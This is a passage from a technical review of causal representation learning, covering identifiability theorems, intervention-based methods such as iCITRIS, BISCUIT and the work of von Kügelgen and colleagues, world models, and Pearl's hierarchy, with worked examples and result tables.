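Lippe and colleagues tried two existing methods for learning the graph. NOTEARS represents the possible arrows by a matrix A of strengths and penalises loops through the quantity

trace(exp(A ∘ A)) − K,

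where K is the number of variables and A ∘ A is the matrix with each entry squared. The quantity is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. For two variables with a single arrow it is 0, and with arrows of strength 1 in both directions it is about 1.09. ENCO, the other method, learns separately whether each arrow exists and which way it points, and uses only interventional data to decide the direction.

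Early in training, the blocks contain an almost arbitrary mixture of variables, so any graph learned from them would be unreliable. Training therefore keeps the graph parameters fixed for the first few passes through the data and then lets them change slowly. If the interventions also remove lagged causes, another network is trained to distinguish real combinations of an intervened block and its parents from shuffled ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which pushes the block towards independence from its parents during interventions.

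### The experiments

The first test used artificial systems of 4, 6 or 9 variables, drawn as colours on an irregular pattern of cells. iCITRIS with ENCO recovered the variables and graphs with only minor errors when the within-step graph was a chain or a random graph. It was somewhat less accurate when every pair of variables had an arrow between them, but still much better than the other methods. With NOTEARS instead, iCITRIS often had trouble finding the direction of the arrows.

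The second test adapted the rendered scenes from the CITRIS experiments by replacing the lagged effects between different variables with eight within-step effects. The third used a simplified game of pinball whose five variables were the left paddle, the right paddle, the ball, the bumpers and the score. When the ball hits a bumper, the bumper lights up and the score rises in the same frame. In both tests, the interventions removed within-step causes but left lagged ones.

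The R² columns give the same two scores as in the CITRIS experiments, where the first should ideally be 1 and the second 0. The error columns count the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one, first within a time step and then across steps. All figures are averages over three training runs. iVAE-AR is a version of iVAE whose hidden variables can depend on one another.

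| Method | Scenes: R² | Scenes: arrow errors | Pinball: R² | Pinball: arrow errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCITRIS with ENCO | 0.96 / 0.07 | 1.67 / 5.67 | 0.99 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 3.00 |
| iCITRIS with NOTEARS | 0.95 / 0.10 | 4.33 / 6.33 | 0.98 / 0.18 | 3.33 / 4.67 |
| CITRIS | 0.90 / 0.23 | 5.67 / 12.67 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 3.00 / 7.67 |
| iVAE | 0.79 / 0.24 | 6.00 / 15.00 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 4.33 / 4.67 |
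| iVAE-AR | 0.74 / 0.29 | 10.67 / 12.33 | 0.47 / 0.15 | 8.00 / 3.67 |

Similar algebra helps to explain the errors of CITRIS. Suppose that z₁ affects a variable y within the step but not across steps:

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + c z₁(t) + e₂(t).

A method that requires independence given the previous step will tend to store v = y − c z₁ instead, which follows

v(t) = 0.5 v(t−1) + 0.5c z₁(t−1) + e₂(t).

The within-step arrow has disappeared, but there is now a lagged arrow from z₁ that the true system does not have. In the test with coloured cells, CITRIS and iVAE did find too many lagged arrows.

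iCITRIS made few errors in pinball although the game violates several of its premises. The ball's motion is deterministic, and the paddles affect the ball only when it is close. The theorem therefore does not explain this success, and it may not carry over to other systems that violate the premises. All three tests also excluded within-step loops, which can easily occur in slow recordings. If a ball deflects off a paddle that is following it, all within one frame, each has affected the other.

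### Doing without interventions that cut the arrows

A learner without such interventions can use other assumptions. IDOL, for instance, relies on sparse influences and varied transitions. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) presents iCReN, a method that needs no intervention targets. It combines sparsity with noise whose distribution changes with a recorded variable, such as the time or an environment label.

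On simulated systems with five hidden variables and 256 labelled environments, iCReN had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.95, compared with 0.47 for IDOL. For within-step arrows, the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones, was 0.95 for iCReN and 0.23 for IDOL. The test conditions favoured iCReN, because the simulation changed the noise between environments, as iCReN's theory requires, and IDOL does not use the environment labels.

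Their theorem does not cover linear transitions with within-step arrows, and the earlier example of z₂ and w shows why sparsity is not enough in that case. If w is the true variable, z₁ affects it both within the step and with a lag, and replacing w with w − c z₁ removes both arrows. Choosing the representation with fewer arrows may therefore give the wrong variable. In their experiments, iCReN recovered within-step arrows less accurately when the transitions were linear.

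### What soft interventions reveal without time order

Several theorems cover the harder case where the data have no time order and consist of separate snapshots, some passive and some taken after interventions. Biologists often have such data, because measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell. The theorems show how much interventions alone can determine about the arrows within a time step.

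Suppose that the hidden variables form a chain,

z₁ = e₁
z₂ = z₁ + e₂
z₃ = z₂ + e₃,

where the noises are independent and have variance 1, and the recording is an unknown linear mixture of the three variables. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show that passive data from such a system always allow a description with no arrows, at least if the learner uses only variances and covariances. It can store e₁, e₂ and e₃ as the variables and treat the arrows as part of the mixing. If the noise is Gaussian, the data contain no further information that could help.

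Soft interventions on each variable reveal more. If the noise is Gaussian, the log density of the chain satisfies

−2 log p(z) = z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)² + (z₃ − z₂)² + constant.

Each term comes from one equation, so an intervention on one variable changes one term. Doubling e₁ changes the first term to z₁²/4, and the difference involves only z₁. Halving the effect of z₁ on z₂ changes the second term to (z₂ − 0.5 z₁)², and the difference involves both z₁ and z₂. The number of directions involved is the rank of the difference between two inverse covariance matrices, so the learner can find it without knowing the variables. The rank is 1 if the target has no causes and 2 if it has some.

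The learner starts with a target of rank 1, sets its direction aside, and looks for an intervention that adds only one new direction. Repeating this identifies each variable's ancestors, the variables with a directed path to it. In the chain, the ancestor of z₂ is z₁, and the ancestors of z₃ are z₁ and z₂.

The ancestors do not determine the direct arrows. Replace z₂ with w = z₂ + z₁, and the same system becomes

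w = 2 z₁ + e₂
z₃ = w − z₁ + e₃.

This description has an extra arrow from z₁ to z₃. If a soft intervention halves the effect of z₁ on z₂, only the equation for w changes, to w = 1.5 z₁ + e₂. If another intervention halves the effect of z₂ on z₃, only the equation for z₃ changes, to z₃ = 0.5 w − 0.5 z₁ + e₃. Both descriptions therefore fit every experiment with one target per intervention. z₃ has the same ancestors in both, but z₁ affects it directly only in the description with the extra arrow.

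The difference matters to someone who wants to stop z₁ from influencing z₃. Holding z₂ fixed does this, but if w is held fixed instead, raising z₁ by 1 lowers z₃ by 1.

Even the ancestor result requires the soft interventions to change how a variable responds to its causes. If they change only the strength of the noise, the learner can again store the noises e₁, e₂ and e₃. Each intervention then changes one of them, and the learned graph has no arrows between them.

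### Perfect interventions and direct arrows

A perfect intervention on z₂ rules out w, as in the time series, because w would still depend on z₁. Squires and colleagues prove that with linear mechanisms and linear mixing, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables (up to order and scale) and all the direct arrows between them. The learner does not need to know in advance which variable each intervention targets. In the chain, it finds arrows from z₁ to z₂ and from z₂ to z₃, but none from z₁ to z₃.

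They also prove that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. For example, if nobody intervenes on z₃, the learner can store e₃ in place of z₃, and the arrow into z₃ disappears from the description. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) finds the same division when interventions have several unknown targets, with soft interventions identifying the ancestors and perfect interventions identifying the direct arrows.

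Finding the arrows from a finite sample can be harder than finding the variables. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) simulated linear systems of five latent variables, with one perfect intervention on each variable. With 5,000 samples and five recorded variables, the mean correlation coefficient between the estimated and true variables rounded to 1.00, but the estimated graph still had an average of 1.55 arrow errors. Doubling the sample reduced this to 0.74. Most of the errors came from the method's estimate of the gradient of the log density, since with the exact gradient the average was below 0.3 at both sample sizes.

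### Recovering arrows from soft interventions with further assumptions

Direct arrows can sometimes be identified without perfect interventions. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, allow a polynomial mixing function, subject to a rank condition. If the hidden variables can also vary in every direction, passive data determine them up to an invertible linear mixture. At least one soft intervention on each variable then provides information about the graph.

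Their method for finding ancestors looks for linear combinations of the variables whose distribution changes under interventions on only one target. This can fail if a combination cancels an effect. In the linear chain, an intervention on z₁ changes z₂ but not z₂ − z₁, which equals e₂. In one of their examples, this cancellation makes it possible to reverse the order of z₁ and z₂. They therefore assume that no such combination can cancel an intervention's effect on the nearest downstream variables.

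Nonlinear mechanisms can satisfy this assumption. Suppose that

z₂ = z₁² + e₂
z₃ = z₂² + e₃,

and an intervention raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 2. The average of z₂ + c z₁ rises from 1 to 2 for every c, so no choice of c hides the effect.

To recover the direct arrows, the learner selects the graph with the fewest arrows among those that fit the data. Replacing z₂ with w = z₂ + z₁ in this nonlinear chain would change the last equation from z₃ = z₂² + e₃ to z₃ = (w − z₁)² + e₃. This would add an arrow from z₁ to z₃, so the learner keeps the original chain.

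The preference gives the wrong answer if the true equation is z₃ = (z₁ + z₂)² + e₃. Here z₁ affects z₃ directly, but in terms of w the equation becomes z₃ = w² + e₃, and the direct arrow from z₁ disappears. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases with a second assumption, that no linear replacement makes a true arrow unnecessary. They show that a true chain satisfies this assumption under mild conditions. But the data cannot distinguish a true chain from an excluded case that looks like one.

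The graph can therefore be identifiable even when the variables are not. Suppose the learner has the correct arrows, from z₁ to z₂ and from z₂ to z₃. It may still store z₃ + z₂ instead of z₃, because z₂ already causes z₃ and the replacement adds no arrow. The model still predicts the recordings from combinations of interventions already in the data, but a person who tried to change only the third stored number might not know which physical quantity to manipulate.

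### What each kind of data recovers

The table collects the results for lagged and within-step arrows. "Variables" means the hidden variables up to order and scale, or the minimal causal variables where noted. The results of Squires and Zhang and their colleagues are for snapshots, so a time series with suitable lagged effects may determine more.

| Arrows | Data | What the learner recovers | Main premises |
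|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged only | Passive | Variables and arrows | Independent noises, no hidden common causes, transitions that vary enough with the past (TDRL) |
| Lagged only | Soft interventions | Minimal causal variables and the arrows between them | Known targets, sufficiently different indicators, faithfulness (CITRIS) |
| Lagged only | Perfect interventions | The same, with all the lagged causes of each original variable | As for soft interventions |
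| Within-step | Passive | Without further assumptions, neither variables nor arrows | None |
| Within-step | Passive | Variables, and either the arrows or a Markov equivalence class | Sparse influences, varied transitions (IDOL) |
| Within-step | Changing noise, no target labels | Variables and arrows | Recorded time or environment, few links, suitable nonlinear transitions (Yamada and colleagues) |
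| Within-step | Soft interventions | Ancestor relations, with the variables still mixed | Linear mechanisms and mixing, an intervention on every variable that changes its response to its causes (Squires and colleagues) |
| Within-step | Soft interventions | Direct arrows, with the variables still mixed | Polynomial mixing, an intervention on every variable, effects and arrows that linear mixing cannot hide (Zhang and colleagues) |
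| Within-step | Perfect interventions, no time order | Variables and direct arrows | Linear mechanisms and mixing, an intervention on every variable (Squires and colleagues) |
| Within-step and lagged | Perfect or partially perfect interventions | Minimal causal variables and the arrows between them | Known targets, no within-step loops, shared range of values, no remaining symmetries (Lippe and colleagues) |

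## When the targets of the interventions are not labelled

Most recordings of an agent at work do not label which variables the agent intervened on. A robot's log records the angles of its motors, but not whether a finger touched an object. A biologist may know that two batches of cells received different drugs without knowing which genes each drug acts on. The learner must then infer the targets along with the variables, which requires further assumptions about the interventions.

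The table orders what a learner may know about an intervention, from most to least.

| What the learner knows | Example in Pong | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Target and value | The program put the left paddle at height 20 | The labels are right |
| Target only | The program moved the left paddle | The labels are right and the indicators differ enough; the variable's scale stays unknown |
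| An action with unknown targets | The player pressed the third button | Each action affects few variables, or switches each variable between only two mechanisms |
| An environment with unknown targets | These 10,000 frames come from a modified game | With unrestricted mechanisms and mixing, perfect interventions on single variables, usually two for each |
| Only that something changed | These two frames differ somehow | Whatever the change did not affect keeps exactly the same value |

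CITRIS belongs in the second row. The third and fourth rows overlap, because an action is formally an environment label for a single time step. In practice, a video also includes the state just before each action, whereas separate environments usually provide unrelated samples.

### What a label rules out

We return to the ball in the oval dish, with Gaussian noise of equal strength along both axes. Button A adds 1 to the ball's position along the long axis, z₁, and button B adds 1 to its position along the short axis, z₂. The table shows how much each button changes the averages of z₁, z₂ and the ball's positions along the diagonals, w₁ and w₂.

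| Variable | Neither | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

As before, labels that give each button a single target rule out the diagonals. Without labels, the learner can keep the diagonals and conclude that each button has two targets, because this description gives every video the same probability as the one with single targets.

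The true description still differs from the other in two ways. Each of its variables has only two averages, while w₁ and w₂ have three each. It also needs only two arrows from buttons to variables, while the diagonals need four. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) uses the first difference, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) uses the second.

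### Two mechanisms for each variable

In BISCUIT, the learner receives the frames and a regime variable R(t), which can be anything known about the agent, such as the position of a robot arm. A hidden binary variable I_i(t) shows whether the agent interacts with variable *i*. It depends on R(t) and on the previous state, so the same arm movement can hit an object in one frame and miss it in another. The model is

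p(z(t) | z(t−1), R(t)) = Π_i p(z_i(t) | z(t−1), I_i(t)).

There are no within-step effects, and each variable has exactly two mechanisms, one for I_i = 0 and one for I_i = 1.

Each variable also needs a distinct interaction pattern, meaning that for every previous state, I_i is not a function of any other I_j. This rules out two variables that always switch together or always switch in opposite directions, and any variable that stays in one mode whatever the agent does.

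Few actions are enough to meet this condition. With n actions, a variable's pattern is a list of n zeros and ones. Of the 2ⁿ possible lists, two are constant and the rest form pairs of opposites that each count as one pattern, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 usable patterns. K variables therefore need ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions if the interactions do not depend on the previous state. For six variables, this means four actions, while LEAP needs 13 regimes.

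The theorem also constrains how the two mechanisms differ. Let

Δ_i = log p(z_i(t) | z(t−1), I_i = 1) − log p(z_i(t) | z(t−1), I_i = 0).

A model that fits the data recovers every variable, up to order and scale, if the patterns are distinct and one of two conditions holds:

- **Dynamics variability:** for every value of z_i(t), there is a previous state for which the second derivative of Δ_i with respect to z_i(t) is not zero.
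- **Time variability:** for every current state, there are K + 1 previous states at which the slopes of Δ_1, …, Δ_K form K linearly independent lists.

An interaction that changes the variance of a Gaussian variable meets the first condition. The second condition can hold when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, a case TDRL could not handle, as long as the effect of an interaction depends on the previous state differently for each variable.

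Suppose instead that eight variables have such noise and that there are five actions. One does nothing, and each of the other four pushes the state by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The four pushes span at most four of the eight dimensions. A rotation within the remaining dimensions leaves every push unchanged, so each rotated variable still has only two averages, although some of them mix the true variables. This cannot happen in the dish, because the two pushes span both dimensions.

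Lippe and colleagues first tested BISCUIT on artificial systems of six and nine variables, in which a robot arm touched coloured tiles. BISCUIT recovered the variables accurately, even with the minimum number of sets of interactions (four and five, respectively). Its learned interaction variables matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 98%.

They then used two simulators. In CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers pushes a cube, and touching an object can change its colour or friction. The regime variable is the motor angles at the current and previous steps. In iTHOR, an agent acts on objects in a kitchen with 18 causal variables, such as the state of the microwave and the position of a plate. The regime variable here is the location of a pixel on the object, as if a user had clicked on it. The table gives the two R² scores from the CITRIS experiments, which should ideally be 1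 and 0, respectively.

| Method | CausalWorld | iTHOR |
|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.15 |
| LEAP | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.45 |
| Earlier version of the method of Lachapelle and colleagues | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| iVAE | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.35 |

The comparison in CausalWorld is weak evidence about identifiability, because the other methods failed to reconstruct the robot's fingers and the cube. BISCUIT avoided this problem by training its autoencoder separately, as CITRIS-NF does. The iTHOR result is better evidence, since the other methods mostly reconstructed those images well but mixed the variables. BISCUIT's remaining errors in iTHOR mainly concerned the egg and the plate, which cannot occupy the same place and which the agent cannot hold at the same time.

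Both simulators violate the theory's assumptions. A finger's effect on the cube depends on the finger's speed and direction, so two mechanisms are not enough to describe it. BISCUIT's interaction variables matched the true collisions with an F1 score of only 50%, partly because they often switched on a frame early. In the kitchen, turning on the stove cooks an egg in the pan within the same time step. BISCUIT could still combine parts of two images into a picture of a raw egg over a lit stove, a state the simulator never produces.

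### Actions that affect few variables

Lachapelle and colleagues allow a variable to have any number of mechanisms. Like BISCUIT, their model has independent noises and no within-step effects. The learner records an action vector a at each step, but not which variables each entry affects. Among the models that fit the data, it chooses one with the fewest arrows from actions to variables.

The argument resembles the one for TDRL. Let v be the function that converts the learned variables ẑ into the true ones, with derivative matrix Dv. Differentiating the log density with respect to the current state and then an earlier action again removes the change-of-variables term:

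∂² log p̂ / ∂ẑ ∂a = Dvᵀ (∂² log p / ∂z ∂a).

In the matrix on the right, the entry for a variable and an action is zero if the action does not affect the variable. When v mixes variables, multiplying by Dvᵀ tends to fill in those zeros, and the learned model then needs extra arrows. The theorem makes this exact if the actions' influence is strong and varied enough. A version for discrete actions covers soft and perfect interventions with several unknown targets.

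Some variables may stay mixed. The learned version of z_i can contain z_j only if every action that affects z_i also affects z_j. To separate the two completely using actions, the learner needs one action that affects z_i but not z_j, and another that affects z_j but not z_i. Every action can have more than one target. For example, three actions are enough for three variables if the first affects z₁ and z₂, the second z₁ and z₃, and the third z₂ and z₃.

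Lagged arrows between the variables can help in the same way. If the learner also keeps these as few as possible, it recovers all variables up to order and scale when every z_i meets the following criterion:

(∩ Pa_j over the effects j of z_i) ∩ (∩ Ch_j over the causes j of z_i) ∩ (∩ Ch_ℓ over the actions ℓ on z_i) = {z_i}.

Here Pa_j is the set of hidden causes of variable *j*, and Ch is the set of variables that a hidden variable or an action affects. In words, no other variable has all the causes, effects and actions that z_i has.

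One example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. Each object's position depends on its own past, the tree can stop the robot, and both the tree and the robot can deflect the ball. Every object meets the criterion, so the learner can separate all three without any actions. If the robot also follows the ball, the two have the same causes and the same effects, and the learner may be unable to separate them. A remote control that drives only the robot lets the learner recover the robot's position, but the learned variable for the ball may still depend on the robot's position because no action affects the ball alone.

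The learner has to count the two kinds of arrow separately. In the example of two rooms that exchange heat, suppose that only one room has a heater. The system has four lagged arrows and one arrow from the heater when it is described by the temperature of each room, and two of each when it is described by their sum and difference. The second description has fewer arrows in total, but the theorem rules it out because it has more arrows from the heater.

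This method works only if the true description is the one in which actions affect few variables. In the house with two central controls, the learner will choose the sum and the difference of the room temperatures, as CITRIS does. The sum and the difference each switch between two mechanisms, so BISCUIT would accept them too.

### Separate environments

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, study snapshots from several environments. In each intervened environment, someone has made a perfect intervention on a single variable, and the learner does not know which one. The variables may affect one another within a snapshot, so there is no past to condition on. The mechanisms and the smooth, invertible mixing function can take any form, but the learner must know how many variables there are.

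Two different interventions on one variable isolate it. Suppose that V₁ has a standard Gaussian distribution and that V₂ = V₁ + e, where e is independent standard Gaussian noise. In one environment, someone replaces V₂ with a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1, and in another with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1. The contributions of V₁ and of the mixing function are the same in both, so they cancel when we subtract one log density from the other:

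log p_second(x) − log p_first(x) = V₂ − 1/2.

The learner can calculate the left side from the recordings without knowing the variables, and the result depends on V₂ alone. With only one intervention on V₂, the learner has to compare it with passive data instead:

log p_first(x) − log p_passive(x) = V₁²/2 − V₁V₂.

This mixes V₂ with its cause.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, assuming faithfulness, one pair of perfect interventions on each variable identifies both the variables (up to order and scale) and the graph. The ratio of the two intervened densities must always rise or always fall as the variable increases, as it does for two Gaussians that differ only in their means. The learner needs no passive data but must know which environments form a pair. Knowing the pairs is almost as good as knowing the targets, because of the equivalence that *Causal Representation Learning from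 General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* proves for interventions on single variables.

With one intervention per variable, the learner may match the environments to the wrong variables unless the targets are labelled. In the example, it might treat the environment that changed V₂ as an intervention on its own first variable, Z₁, which causes Z₂. The quantity V₁²/2 − V₁V₂ would then depend on Z₁ alone, so Z₁ would be a mixture of V₁ and V₂.

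Without labels, the learner can check the other environment, where the intervention actually changed V₁. Under the mistaken reading, it changed Z₂, so the distribution of Z₁ should be the same as in the passive data, and so should the average of V₁²/2 − V₁V₂. If the intervention raised the variance of V₁ from 1 to 4, that average changes from −0.5 to −2, and the learner can reject the mistaken reading. For two variables, passive data and one perfect intervention on each are enough if the learner can detect the mismatch through some comparison of this kind. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this requirement a genericity condition and argue that it fails only when the mechanisms and interventions happen to be finely tuned to each other.

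They conjecture that a similar result holds for more variables. This is harder to prove because n variables allow n! − 1 wrong matchings, which is five for three variables and 40,319 for eight. They tested the two-variable theorem on 50 simulated systems by fitting a separate model for each possible graph and matching. In most cases the correct model fitted new data best, and only the correct model recovered the variables.

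### Finding the pairs

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, still require two perfect interventions per variable but do not tell the learner which environments intervene on the same variable. Without this pairing, the learner also needs passive data. The result no longer requires assuming faithfulness.

Their method uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. A perfect intervention on V_i changes the score, compared with passive data, only in the coordinates of V_i and its direct causes. Between two interventions on the same V_i, the score differs only in the coordinate of V_i. The learner tries each way of pairing the environments and looks for variables that fit three requirements:

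1. Within each pair, the score differs in only one coordinate, and each pair has a different one.
2. Compared with passive data, both members of a pair change the same coordinates.
3. No two variables appear to be direct causes of each other.

A wrong pairing never satisfies all three. With the right pairing, the comparison with passive data also reveals each variable's direct causes, and hence the graph.

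Varıcı and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct pairs in their simulations, so they did not test the search. The error in the variables, shown below, is relative to the variables' size, so a learner that always guessed zero would score 1. Each range covers three different numbers of recorded variables.

| Hidden variables | Expected arrows | Score differences | Error in variables | Arrow errors |
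|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Exact | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | Estimated | 0.86–1.19 | 4.4–5.1 |
| 8 | 14 | Exact | 0.16–0.24 | 1.50–1.56 |
| 8 | 14 | Estimated | 0.69–0.81 | 10.5–11.9 |

With estimated scores, the learned graphs for five variables were about as inaccurate as a graph with no arrows. There were only 100 samples per graph for five variables and 300 for eight. More data might help, but the theorem assumes exact scores, so it can't be used to predict how much.

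### Fewer environments, or less to recover

With linear models, far fewer environments are sometimes enough. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a model where each intervention can have several targets, a number of environments proportional to log *d* can identify *d* hidden variables, their graph and the unknown targets. The number of interventions would have to grow at this rate even if all the variables were measured and all the targets labelled. By contrast, *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) proves that with soft interventions on single variables, the number needed can grow with *d*² in the worst case.

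Omitting the passive data can make the arrows unidentifiable. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* gives an example with two variables and one perfect intervention on each. In the Gaussian case, the learner has two covariance matrices, one from each environment, and some linear change of variables always makes both diagonal. The learner can therefore describe both environments without any arrow, even if V₁ strongly affects V₂. Passive data would provide a third covariance matrix, and the same change of variables generally would not make it diagonal.

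A learner can also try to recover only the graph. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough to determine the graph. It does not assume linear equations, faithfulness or a known number of hidden variables.

### Knowing only that something changed

Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, use pairs of samples from before and after a random intervention, without labels for the intervention's target or kind. They prove that such pairs identify the representation under mild assumptions.

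The pairs make up for the missing labels because the noise is the same before and after the intervention. If an intervention moves the right paddle and no other variable depends on the paddle's position, every other variable keeps the same value, so the learner can look for a description in which few numbers change. Two consecutive frames of an ordinary video do not form such a pair, because new noise enters between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues classify these pairs as counterfactual data and note that they are harder to obtain than separate data sets.

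### World models

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use such models to compare actions before the machine takes one. Good predictions alone do not show that the model has recovered the true state or the effect of each action.

Several 2026 results concern joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which encode each frame as a list of numbers and predict the next frame's encoding instead of its pixels. One variant, LeJEPA, also pushes the encodings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the network from giving every frame the same encoding. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, under Gaussian assumptions, LeJEPA recovers the hidden state up to a linear map, but leaves the effect of actions for later work.

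Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add the actions. Their system is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B a(t) + noise,

where the state, actions and noise are Gaussian and each hidden variable has variance 1. The frame is an arbitrary invertible function of the state. The best possible encoder and predictor then recover Qz and Q(Az + Ba), where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold.

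The first condition is on R, the covariance matrix of the part of the next state that the current state and action predict. The smallest eigenvalue of R must exceed the square of the largest, which ensures that no curved function of the state is easier to predict than the state itself. For the ball in the oval dish without actions, with its state rescaled to variance 1, the eigenvalues are 0.81 and 0.01. Since 0.01 is less than 0.81² ≈ 0.66, the theorem gives no guarantee. With eigenvalues of 0.64 and 0.49, the condition holds because 0.49 exceeds 0.64² ≈ 0.41.

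The second condition is that the actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. Suppose that the true equation is z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + a(t) + noise, and that the operator always chooses a(t) = −0.5 z(t). The equation z(t+1) = 0.4 z(t) + noise, in which the action has no effect, then fits the recording equally well. If the operator departs from this rule by a random amount with variance 0.01, unlimited data determine the action's effect, but a model with a small training error can still make large mistakes when the departures are larger. An error in the action's coefficient adds 100 times as much squared error for a departure of size 1 as it does on average in training. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that this amplification can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the direction where the actions vary least.

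An agent's behavior can also prevent recovery of the state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports that the method recovered the state of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, when the arm moved randomly in all directions. The method failed when the arm followed a goal-directed policy, because the arm then visited only a small part of its range.

Some kinds of planning still work when the rotation Q is unknown. For example, the model can be used to bring the state close to a target, because rotation preserves distances and the model correctly predicts the effect of each recorded action. But the learned numbers may measure position along the diagonals of the dish, so we cannot tell from the model what it would mean to change one hidden variable alone. Finding the axes would require a further assumption, such as sparse actions or two mechanisms per variable.

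*World Action Verifier* (2026) uses sparsity in this way. Its theory takes two results from earlier work, including Lachapelle's. The first is that sparse mechanisms can make the hidden variables identifiable up to order and scale. The second gives conditions under which the change in a subset of these variables reveals which action the agent took, up to relabelling. The guarantee therefore depends on the environment's mechanisms being sparse.

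When a human or another robot demonstrates a task, the state also affects the actions. *CausalWAM* (2026) studies models that learn to predict both the frames and the demonstrator's actions. Matching their joint distribution does not by itself identify the full hidden state. The paper therefore aims only to separate the block of variables that the demonstrator used to choose actions from the remaining variables. For a robot learning from a video how to pour, this could mean separating the position of the cup from the colour of the wall.

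## Whether interventions inside a time series belong to any of Pearl's levels

Researchers often classify causal representation learning methods by where the data they use falls in Pearl's hierarchy. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), for example, places its own method at level 2 because it learns from interventional data. It places work by Khemakhem and colleagues, who developed iVAE, at level 1, and methods that use observations from before and after an intervention at level 3.

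The case for such labels is that they describe which distributions the learner sees, and every identifiability theorem starts from such a description. Someone with only level 1 data can therefore ignore every theorem that requires interventions. In the linear Gaussian chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, a learner can recover the variables and the arrows from perfect interventions on each variable, but can recover neither from passive snapshots. Komanduri and colleagues explain that an intervention changes only the mechanism of its target, so interventional data vary in the way that identifiability proofs need.

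Recordings such as those used by CITRIS, where someone intervenes now and then while the process keeps running, are harder to place.

### Why such recordings seem to fit neither level

Yao and colleagues, whose four grades of identifiability appeared in the first section, argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that these recordings are neither interventional nor counterfactual in the usual sense. The ball and paddle from the first section illustrate the argument:

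B(t) = 0.9 B(t−1) + U_B(t)
P(t) = 0.5 P(t−1) + 0.5 B(t−1) + U_P(t),

where both noises have variance 1. Suppose that the ball is at 2 and the paddle at 1. At the next step the noise terms are U_B = 0.3 and U_P = −0.2, and someone puts the paddle at −1.

| | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded one step earlier | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded at the intervention | 2.1 | −1 |
| Same step and same noise, without the intervention | 2.1 | 1.3 |
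| Same intervention in a new run | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.3 | −1 |

A level 2 probability averages over all settings of the noise, and each new run of an experiment draws a new setting. In a new run, the ball could be almost anywhere when the paddle moves to −1. In the recording, the noise from earlier steps has already brought the ball to 2. Yao and colleagues conclude that a change made partway through a recording is not a traditional intervention, because it does not redraw the noise.

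A level 3 comparison keeps all the noise the same and changes only the intervention. In the example, the paddle would be at −1 instead of 1.3, and the ball would be at 2.1 either way. But the camera never records the version without the intervention. It records the previous frame, and between the two frames the ball moves from 2 to 2.1 although nobody touched it.

### A model with a variable for each time step

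There is a reply to the point about level 2. If the model has a separate copy of every variable for each time step, putting the paddle at −1 is an ordinary perfect intervention on one variable, P(t). The distribution of the ball's height given the previous state,

P(B(t) | do(P(t) = −1), B(t−1) = 2, P(t−1) = 1),

is then a level 2 quantity, because it involves only one intervention. Conditioning on the past does not change its level, since an intervention at step t cannot affect earlier variables.

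Intervening in a time series does not require resampling the past, just as doctors in a drug trial do not resample a patient's medical history before giving the drug. The doctors sample many patients with different histories. A learner with a single recording instead samples many time steps, each with new values of the noise terms U_B(t) and U_P(t).

Treating time steps as samples relies on time invariance and on the previous state containing everything relevant about the past. Suppose a button pushes a ball by an amount k that differs from one dish to another. A recording of one dish, however long, can reveal only that dish's k, because k is part of the noise that is never resampled within a recording. To estimate the average effect over all dishes, which is also a level 2 quantity, the learner needs recordings of many dishes.

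The way Yao and colleagues treat time series mathematically is compatible with the reply. They describe these recordings by an equation between transition distributions,

p(z_A(t) | z(t−1)) = p(z̃_A(t) | z(t−1)),

where A is the set of variables that nobody intervened on at step t, and z̃ is the state under the intervention. In the model with a variable for each step, the left side is a level 1 distribution and the right side a level 2 distribution. Their objection is correct for a model of a single moment, which has one ball height and one paddle height.

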